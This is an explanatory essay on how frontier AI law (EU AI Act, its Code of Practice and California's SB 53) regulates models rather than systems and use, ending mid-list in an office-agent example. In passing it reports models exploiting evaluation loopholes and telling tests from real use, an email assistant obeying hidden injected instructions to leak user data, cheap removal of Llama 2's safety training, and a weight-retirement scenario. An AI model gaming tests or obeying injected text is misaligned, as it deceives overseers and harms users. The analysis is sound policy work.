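# How AI Law Came to Regulate Models, and the Risks That Arise in Systems and Use

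## Models, systems, agents and the place where risk is measured

Frontier AI regulation is the part of AI law that deals with the most capable general-purpose AI, the kind that can write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation. Its main texts are the European Union's AI Act of 2024, with its Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The frontier provisions of these laws mainly cover the companies that train the largest models and the decisions those companies make before and at release. Developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities when legislators took up the subject. Some researchers now doubt that the model alone is the right thing to examine.

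An AI model is a computer program that has learned to perform tasks from examples, whereas older software followed rules a programmer wrote. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the model affects the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Researchers call a model that can do many kinds of tasks a foundation model, and EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model.

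A company turns a model into a product by adding components such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests. The result is an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which combines several models with such components, as an example of a system. European lawmakers draw a similar distinction, which has its own legal consequences.

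### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer runs a capability evaluation on a bare model to test whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon. The developer then releases the model in three ways. A member of the public types questions into a chat window on the developer's website. A software firm connects the same model to its live servers and lets it edit code and run commands with little supervision. A stranger downloads the published weights and trains the copy further on examples of obeying requests that the original refused. How much can we learn from the evaluation result about each case?

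Model tests tell us a fair amount about chat use, because most of them already resemble a chat, with a text prompt and a scored text reply. Even so, the score depends on how the testers pose the question. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same test items and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras attributes the gap to measurement rather than to a difference in the models' underlying safety, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a second AI model judged the open-ended ones.

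The software firm's case is harder. The firm has wrapped the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan. The model now works as an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains how far this is from a question-and-answer test. In its example, a test question describes an email telling a model that its developer will retire its weights the next day. An agent at work would have to infer this from file listings, chat messages and documents accumulated over time, and its scaffold would then turn its output into real actions.

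The damage those actions could do depends on the permissions the firm has granted, which the developer did not set. The firm's own risk assessors may be no better placed than the developer to judge it. They have to approve a system whose possible activities nobody can list beforehand, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and they usually narrow what the agent may do until it fits an ordinary risk assessment.

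Gringras also measured how much models' safety scores change when the models run inside a scaffold. He tested six leading models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the pooled safety score by only 0.8 points, within the two-point margin he had set in advance as too small to matter. The third, called map-reduce, splits a task among several copies of the model and merges their answers. It lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points. Much of that decline seems to have occurred because the splitting step removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies were answering a different kind of question.

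The averages hide large differences. On the same flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Testing the bare model would not have shown which way its score would move, and Gringras concludes that testers need to examine each configuration separately. However, his benchmarks consist of questions and involve no live servers, so they help show whether safety scores carry over but provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities.

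Whether the developer's test results still apply to the stranger's copy depends on what the developer measured. If the developer measured how often the model refuses dangerous requests, the result no longer applies, because refusal is a safeguard (a measure meant to prevent harm) and the stranger has trained it away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than 200 dollars of computing. If the developer measured what the model can do when it does not refuse, the result is still useful as a rough lower estimate of what the copy can do.

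### From training to use

A model goes through a series of stages before it reaches any of these settings, and who controls it, or can see what happens to it, changes along the way.

One company directs a model's training. It collects and cleans data, then trains the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for capability, and a developer can conveniently calculate it before any testing. A second phase, post-training, includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset that can sharpen a skill or teach the model to refuse certain requests. Some developers publish a good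 deal about their work, but the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models.

The developer also runs the tests, sometimes with outside evaluators or government institutes. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt, so Bengio and colleagues think it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The public learns the results largely from documents the developer writes, such as the "system cards" that accompany new models.

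Deployment means putting a system into use, which can happen before release. Companies use their own models internally, sometimes long before the public can, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) documents. One important use is research on the next model. Internal use is therefore upstream of release, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what employees do with them. They need this information for oversight, but only oversight could compel companies to disclose it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of internally deployed models, partly through the periodic reports that American and European rules require.

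How a developer releases a model determines how much control it keeps. It can keep the weights closed and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), where it can filter and log the requests and shut off access. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, stress that publishing the weights is irreversible, that the risks of a published model spread across borders, and that users can remove its safeguards with relative ease.

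Often one company develops a model and another integrates it into a product, such as a customer-service chatbot. Standards for managing AI risk ask each organisation to work out whether it is a provider, producer or customer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier AI blurs these roles, since one company may hold several and a customer who fine-tunes a model becomes partly a producer. There is also no standard way to list which components a product depends on or who is responsible for the connections between them. In their account, these problems create blind spots at the points of integration.

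Once the system is in use, the deploying firm decides what the system may access, and the firm's staff decide what to ask of it. The model's developer may see requests that pass through its API, but it does not normally see what happens on the firm's servers as a result, and it sees nothing of an open-weight copy running on someone else's machine. A cloud company renting out the hardware may know how much computing a customer uses without knowing what for. The *Singapore Consensus* spreads responsibility for agents across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, on the ground that none of them can make an agent safe alone.

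Testing before release is attractive because one identifiable company still holds the weights, can change the model, and can refuse to release it. After release, control and knowledge pass to many parties, some of them unknown. That is also why testing so early raises a worry, since much of what determines the outcome has yet to happen.

### Model-level governance and how it weakens

*Position*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines model-level governance as "governance measures informed by an AI model's capability profile". For example, a developer might test a model for dangerous capabilities and then restrict access to its weights or train it to forget hazardous knowledge. Export controls on chips and legal protection for whistleblowers fall outside the definition because neither depends on what a particular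 model can do. Most practice so far has concentrated on the period before release, but Goemans and colleagues also count the monitoring of released models under the EU's Code of Practice as model-level governance.

They find that the approach depends on the assumption that a model's capabilities are determined mainly by the computing power and data used to train it. For some years this was a reasonable working rule. Researchers had found regular relationships between the scale of training and performance. Large training runs were also so expensive that only a few companies could attempt them, so safety work naturally centered on those companies.

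Testing and safeguards form a short causal chain. The developer discovers a dangerous ability, applies a safeguard that matches it, and relies on the remaining, undiscovered abilities being few or harmless. Goemans and colleagues identify a way for each step to go wrong:

- *Elicitation failure* occurs when developers find it harder to draw out what their models will be able to do in other people's hands. The software firm in the example above might build a better scaffold than any the testers tried.
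- *Mitigation failure* occurs when developers find a dangerous ability but have more difficulty containing it. The stranger's copy illustrates this, since the developer may know exactly what the model can do and have no means left to restrain it.
- *Overhang cost* is the expected harm from missing a capability. Testers might overlook no more than before and still leave the public in greater danger, if what they overlook has become more dangerous.

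Their paper deals mostly with elicitation failure. They argue that pre-release testing alone may become "structurally inefficient" because a growing share of progress comes from non-model gains, meaning improvements that do not depend on a better base model. The main sources they name are tools, extra computing at the time of use and access to restricted data.

Goemans and colleagues also answer an objection to their own case. Many of the striking demonstrations of what a scaffold can add used models at or near the frontier, so the base model may still limit what anyone can achieve and remain the best point at which to intervene. They largely accept this but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the newest models still reach the highest level. They would keep model-level governance and add other forms to it. Nine of the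 paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a developer bound by model-level rules, though the argument would add to the duties of some firms outside the frontier laboratories as well.

Capability is also an imperfect measure of risk. Safety engineers usually express risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Frontier developers more often set capability thresholds, levels of performance at which they promise to add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues regard these thresholds as a proxy that captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside conditions, such as who is likely to attack and how. The risk from a model's use could therefore rise or fall without the model crossing a threshold.

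### Two claims about the laws

Criticism of frontier AI laws tends to run together a claim about their coverage and a claim about their origin.

Critics of the laws' coverage say they give too little weight to risks that appear only when someone adds tools to a model, modifies it, runs it alongside other agents or uses it in a particular institution. Bengio and colleagues lend some support to the premise in the Safety Report, where they write that risks also arise from a model's interactions with people, organisations and other technologies. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) goes further, arguing that vendors, regulators and buyers all look for the danger in the model, when in its own data on small and medium-sized firms the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that the firm had probably not consciously made. This finding concerns whether agents followed the rules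 of their task in ordinary businesses, and it may not extend to weapons or large cyberattacks, which the frontier laws mainly address.

Even if the premise holds, the charge does not automatically follow, because a statute can impose a duty on a model's developer and still require tests that reproduce the conditions of use. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, argues that a suitable evaluation should account for access conditions and integration into platforms, and trace the path from the model to the harm. Judging how much of the risk a law leaves uncovered therefore requires reading what its duties demand, since the name of the regulated object reveals little.

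The claim about origin is that any such gap exists because legislators adopted the developers' practice. Showing this takes more historical evidence than the fact that company frameworks came first. Goemans and colleagues describe safety work focusing on a small number of companies because training costs so much, and regulators focusing on the same companies' decisions. That sequence is equally consistent with imitation and with two groups responding to the same circumstance, since a legislator who had never read a company's safety policy might still have aimed at the few firms able to train such models. The gap and the borrowing are also separate questions, because the laws might neglect use and modification for reasons unconnected with the developers, or might have borrowed heavily from company practice and corrected its omissions.

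## From company capability tests to statutory duties

Legislators had their own reasons to regulate models, and these had been published by 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that the law should apply to companies that train the most capable models, and should do so before the models are released. The paper had twenty-four authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

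### Why start with the model

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the duties they propose would fall on a developer before anyone knows what its model can do. The definition leaves out narrow systems, such as a model that searches for toxic compounds. The builder of a model like that usually intends the harm or can foresee it, which makes liability easier to establish.

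Many AI rules of the time, enacted or proposed, dealt with settings such as policing and critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks, partly because dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance tends to rise smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Nobody can test for every task a general model might perform. Users also discover abilities the developer missed, and fine-tuning or new tools can add more after release. If the developer cannot predict which user will find a dangerous ability, a rule addressed to hospitals or police forces may not cover that user.

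Developers also have weak control over a model once it is released. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email assistant that receives a message with hidden instructions to send out its user's data, and follows them. Developers are even less able to guard against abilities they have not found.

Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta released its LLaMa model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for the weights, but within a week users had posted them online. A Stanford team then spent less than 600 dollars fine-tuning LLaMa to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that such imitations fall short of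 the original. Thieves could also take a model before its release. Once criminals or a hostile government have a copy, no regulator can reach them, and a legal duty has little effect on anyone after the developer.

The other reasons are practical. A company needs to know before it starts training whether the law will apply to its model, so the legal definition can't depend on test results. According to Anderljung and colleagues, training compute meets this need and is simple and objective. They give 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold and add that a company able to pay for so much computing can probably also pay for compliance. A regulator would have only a handful of developers to supervise, and smaller firms that build products on these models could rely on safety work the developers had already done.

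They acknowledged what could undermine this approach. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Another company can also take a published model that falls below the threshold and train it further until it crosses. If millions of people could one day build such models, they write, regulators might have to put more effort into governing use. The non-model gains that Goemans and colleagues describe strengthen the case for that shift.

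The paper covers use in some detail, although some critics trace the neglect of use to this line of argument. Anderljung and colleagues write that the harmfulness of a model's action "may depend almost entirely on context" that its developers cannot see. They want developers to repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, for instance every three months, to account for new fine-tuning methods and tools. They also want outside testers to work with the features customers would have, in conditions close to real use.

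### The objection and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, examining a model cannot show whether it is safe, because the question makes no sense until someone specifies a setting in which people will use it.

Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the model has no access to. The same model could therefore write identical text for a marketing department and a fraudster, and only the fraudster's use would be harmful. A developer trying to prevent phishing by training the model would have to train it not to write emails.

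Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology and political persuasion. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. In persuasion, research they cite found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false material did. A propagandist could ask a truthful model to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses do for phishing. They would keep adversarial testing of models as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since they hold that any model can be misused.

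Cullen O'Keefe, one of the six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* and then at OpenAI, replied on 2 May 2024 in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, in a post titled "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". He granted that they had made important points, but argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or the setting in which people use it. In his view, choosing between them takes skill, and a general rule against either kind of intervention does not help.

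The two texts disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where one can find out whether an output will do harm, while O'Keefe asks where one can usefully act, so both can be right about the same case. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether a given user plans to release a pathogen, but a developer may still reduce the danger by removing the model's knowledge of how to design one.

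Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule, because a model could simply refuse to produce them. A reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented, so it would have to refuse all intimate images. They conceded the point, and added that many developers reasonably choose to do that anyway, at least for closed models. Whether a developer should train a model to refuse a whole category therefore depends on how much legitimate use the refusal would block. Refusing sexual images of children blocks none, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training the model to refuse them matters. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd. They also accept that testing models makes sense where the harm comes from wrong answers, as when voters rely on a chatbot for information about an election.

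Biology is the hard case. Anderljung and colleagues imagine an assistant that can help to develop new vaccines and can also predict which variants of a pathogen would escape vaccine immunity. Refusing all such requests would sacrifice its help with vaccines, so the phishing argument has force here. But Narayanan and Kapoor also relied on the fact that, in early 2024, models mostly supplied information already on the internet while the laboratory work remained difficult. Both sides agree that the relevant measure is what a model adds to the means people already have. Models add more as they come to help with the laboratory steps, and a failure of the later defences could be catastrophic, whereas a missed phishing email usually is not. O'Keefe's position is therefore stronger for biology than for email.

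*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes a high-level proposal to give outputs that could be used for good or harm only to verified users, instead of refusing or trusting everyone. This would supply some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say the model lacks. But it relies on the developer's service, so it would not help with models whose weights are public.

Agents complicate the phishing example too. A model that writes a single email has only that email in its context. An agent that picks the target, writes the message and builds the fake login page would have most of the crime in its context, so a developer could more plausibly train it to stop. An attacker could respond by dividing the work among separate accounts, which would hide the context again.

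None of this settles whom the law should bind. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, because an analyst who can read hundreds of requests from one account can judge intent better than a model that sees only one request. This duty falls on the company that runs the model and does not require an assessment of the model itself. They also warn about leaving testing to developers. A developer that finds its model produces dangerous text can retrain it and avoid bad publicity. But if it finds that the model can help carry out a hacking campaign, it may have no remedy and would have to admit to releasing the model knowingly, which gives it a reason not to test for that ability.

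### Company frameworks and their counterparts in law

Developers had meanwhile begun to publish policies describing what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Companies called them "responsible scaling policies", "preparedness frameworks" and other names, and researchers now usually call them frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve that were published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. A typical framework sets thresholds for capability or risk, explains how the company will assess its models and lists the safeguards it will apply. Many also include some commitment to pause.

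California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Its text, which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. Three closely match what the companies were already writing.

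| Step | Company frameworks | What SB 53 requires the developer to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and evaluation | Levels of capability or risk, and a process for assessing models against them | How it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, in several tiers if it wishes |
| Mitigation | Safeguards such as tighter security for the weights and limits on misuse | How it applies mitigations based on the results of those assessments |
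| Release decision | A commitment to pause, often in phrases such as "may consider" | How it reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company |

Both columns follow the same sequence, which is the causal chain that Goemans and colleagues attribute to model-level governance. The statute is less strict at the last step, since it requires a developer to explain how it decides but never requires it to hold a model back. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

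The wording of these frameworks matters because a developer that breaks its own framework may face a civil penalty of up to one million dollars, and a vague framework is difficult to break. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, an organization that advocates more demanding standards, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored the documents, not the companies' conduct. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on finding risks they had not already listed, because the frameworks concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even so, a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored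 54 percent, so the companies could have promised considerably more without inventing new practices.

SB 53 corrects some of these weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. Under the statute, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The statute also requires a transparency report, but a developer can meet this duty by including the information in a system card, which companies already produced.

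The EU's AI Act has a similar core. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. A provider that signs the Code of Practice must also give the European AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, according to Stelling and colleagues. European regulators thus took up the companies' framework document but set more of its terms.

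### Testing the claim of inheritance

Similarity alone is poor evidence that legislators borrowed from developers, because both were responding to the same technology. Better evidence would be something that independent drafting is unlikely to produce, such as an open acknowledgement, a shared detail that the problem does not require, or legislative wording that changes to match the companies' own.

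In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature says that the major developers have already established frontier AI frameworks as "an industry best practice", and that mandatory reporting is necessary because not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill required "safety and security protocols", which amendments changed to frontier AI frameworks.

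Anderljung and colleagues had openly proposed that developers pilot safety practices with academics and civil society, that these practices grow into standards, and that the standards eventually become legal requirements. Schuett and colleagues later gave the reasoning in more detail. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators lack expertise and information and are better at judging a company's practice than at writing detailed rules. Because developers' incentives differ from the public interest, Schuett and colleagues would pair broad legal principles with close oversight and make the rules more specific over time. California adopted the plan's reliance on company practice but much less of its oversight.

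Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a compute threshold, and SB 53 uses the same number. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked in 2024 that policymakers seemed to have converged on it "rather arbitrarily". The number probably did not come from company frameworks, whose thresholds concern capability and risk. It circulated among people who write about AI policy, some of whom worked for the developers. Members of this small community moved between laboratories, research institutes and government consultations, so it is too simple to say that the laws copied the companies.

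The bill's politics also suggest more than simple imitation. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened the working group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. To answer opponents, legislators then dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally with confidential summaries.

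Three other explanations would account for a focus on models even if the legislators had never seen a company framework.

The first is the subject of the law. SB 53 concerns foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A legislator worried about harm on that scale would naturally begin with the most capable models, and according to the findings, the state wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The law's subject explains why it ignores biased hiring software. It does less to explain the form of the duties, because a legislature concerned with engineered pandemics could also have regulated the companies that make synthetic DNA, which Anderljung and colleagues wanted to screen their orders. The drafters had at least considered harm that a model causes together with other software.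 The statute excludes such harm if the model did not materially contribute to it, which implies that it covers the harm when the model did.

Ease of measurement explains the compute threshold better than borrowing from companies does. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions and to consider a regulator's concerns, including whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a broader version of this explanation, arguing that people believe safety is a property of models because it would be "convenient for everyone" if it were. Companies would know when they could release a model, researchers could apply their technical methods, and it would be clear whom to blame. The belief could therefore have spread without one group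 copying it from another.

The remaining explanation is that other laws already govern use. Anderljung and colleagues presented frontier regulation as a complement to sector-specific rules and urged governments to address the risks of existing systems as well. On this view, a frontier statute can sensibly leave hospitals and banks to other laws. But the explanation holds only where those laws apply, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves argued for regulating models because sector rules miss users outside a few regulated industries. When a business connects a model to its servers, other laws may cover some of the resulting harms but not others.

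Europe comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its legislators began by regulating uses. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by application, before the frontier companies began to publish frameworks, and the rules for general-purpose models came later in the negotiations. These dates are consistent with the law having inherited its focus on models from the company frameworks. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the technology changed and the law followed. In mid-2023, Anderljung and colleagues avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse their subject with the category in the EU's draft, which shows that the category was in circulation before nearly all the company frameworks existed. The duties to evaluate models and mitigate systemic risk appear in a text that passed in May 2024, after American developers had made voluntary safety commitments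 to the White House. Its drafters could have drawn on those commitments or on the EU's existing category, and only the drafts and amendments could show which.

In both places, the evidence for borrowing is strongest for the framework as a legal instrument and weakest for the decision to regulate models at all. The EU kept its rules on applications when it added rules on models, so any gap in European law would have to come from how the Act separates the two and what it requires for each.

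## Model and system as separate legal objects in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and a company's duties depend largely on which it supplies. The distinction rests on a few definitions, all in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online copy of the Act. Disputes about how the law treats AI agents often depend on a phrase in one of these definitions.

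### The definitions

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers a spam filter, a chatbot and an agent that books flights, regardless of the kind of model inside.

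The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks however its developer markets it, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed, which limits the law's reach over testing before release.

The Act defines risk as safety engineers do, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its definition of systemic risk is narrower than the phrase suggests. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental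 rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the companies from the model's developer to the final customer. Read literally, this definition excludes any harm that a much weaker model could cause just as easily, however many people suffer it.

The general-purpose AI system falls between model and system. It runs on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, as ChatGPT does. A downstream provider is any company that supplies an AI system containing a model, whether the company made the model or obtained it from someone else. A laboratory that puts its own model into its own chatbot is therefore also a downstream provider.

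The Act uses three other terms to assign responsibility. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies this to agents in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, reasoning that an agent is also a system because it typically contains at least one general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface. A plain chat window is enough to turn a model into a system, and adding one need not make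 the product any more dangerous.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules on a model continue to apply after a company integrates the model into a system. One product can therefore be subject to two sets of duties, with a different company responsible for each.

### Duties that follow the model

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, and provide it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless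 the model carries systemic risk.

A model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission's guidance on agents adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in such a designation.

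The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but that it had not committed to an update. The threshold dates from 2023, and tens of models were about to pass it. Anderljung and colleagues had worried that a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models. The newer complaint is that it will catch many models that are no longer exceptional, and a threshold can have both problems.

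Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, places further duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists incident reporting and notifying the Commission, and gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for all the model duties.

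Article 55 places the duty on the company that made the model, but the risks the company must consider include those from other people's use of it. This complicates the criticism that European law addresses only the model. How much this wider duty adds depends on what the company must do to find out how people use the model.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice turns these general duties into procedures. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how it works. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in some other way.

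A provider carries out an open search for risks, starting from the model's capabilities and how they are likely to appear in deployment, and checks each candidate against the Act's criteria for systemic risk. Whatever it finds, it must also assess four fixed risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control over the AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The open search is a clear improvement on the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, most of which did almost nothing to look for unfamiliar risks. But a danger found this way does not count as a systemic risk if it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

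The provider then assesses the risks by evaluating the model, working through scenarios of how harm could come about, and estimating how bad the harm would be. Independent outside evaluators have a key role. The provider must also gather information from beyond the model itself, such as incident reports and user feedback, and the evaluations must cover models working with tools and scaffolds. The Code recognises coordination failures and collusion between AI systems as sources of risk.

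After assessing a risk, the provider decides whether it is acceptable. The provider applies risk tiers tied to the model's capabilities and adds a safety margin for uncertainty, later gains in capability and the limits of its assessments and safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, the provider must restrict or forgo deployment, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. California's SB 53 has no counterpart to this step. The European rule still leaves much of the judgement to the provider, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such discretion could weaken the constraints on agents.

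Monitoring continues after release and informs decisions about whether a model may stay in use, but it shows the provider little of what happens on its customers' servers.

### Duties that follow the system

The demanding duties for systems depend on whether they are classified as high-risk under Article 6. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes to that classification. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and requires an outside conformity assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

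The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks continuously, arrange for human oversight, meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and show through a conformity assessment that the system complies. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm are excepted, but a provider who relies on this exception must document why it applies.

Few duties apply to a system outside the high-risk class. Its provider must avoid practices the Act prohibits, such as harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 has had to follow transparency rules if the system interacts with people or generates content.

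*The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry group AAIF, points out that an agent's task and setting determine whether it is high-risk, and that a powerful model alone does not make it so. The Act therefore classifies models by capability and, independently, systems by purpose. Neither classification accounts for the permissions a particular customer grants, such as access to a bank account or a live server.

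The two sets of rules also take effect at different times. The model duties already apply. The duties on high-risk systems were due to follow, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them after delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to product-related systems from 2 August 2028. For now, European law on advanced AI focuses on models much more than the Act's design would suggest.

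### An office agent on another company's model

Suppose a start-up sells an office agent that reads a customer's email, drafts replies, edits shared files and places orders with suppliers. The agent runs on another company's model, which carries systemic risk. The start-up reaches the model through an API and has not retrained it. (Heavy retraining could make the start-up a model provider too. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at a third of the relevant training compute.) The start-up's instructions, contracts, terms of service and advertising all exclude the uses in Annex III, so the agent is not high-risk.

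The Act distributes the duties as follows:

- The model's developer owes everything in Articles 53 and 55. It documents and tests the model, informs the start-up of its capabilities and limits, mitigates systemic risks and reports serious incidents.
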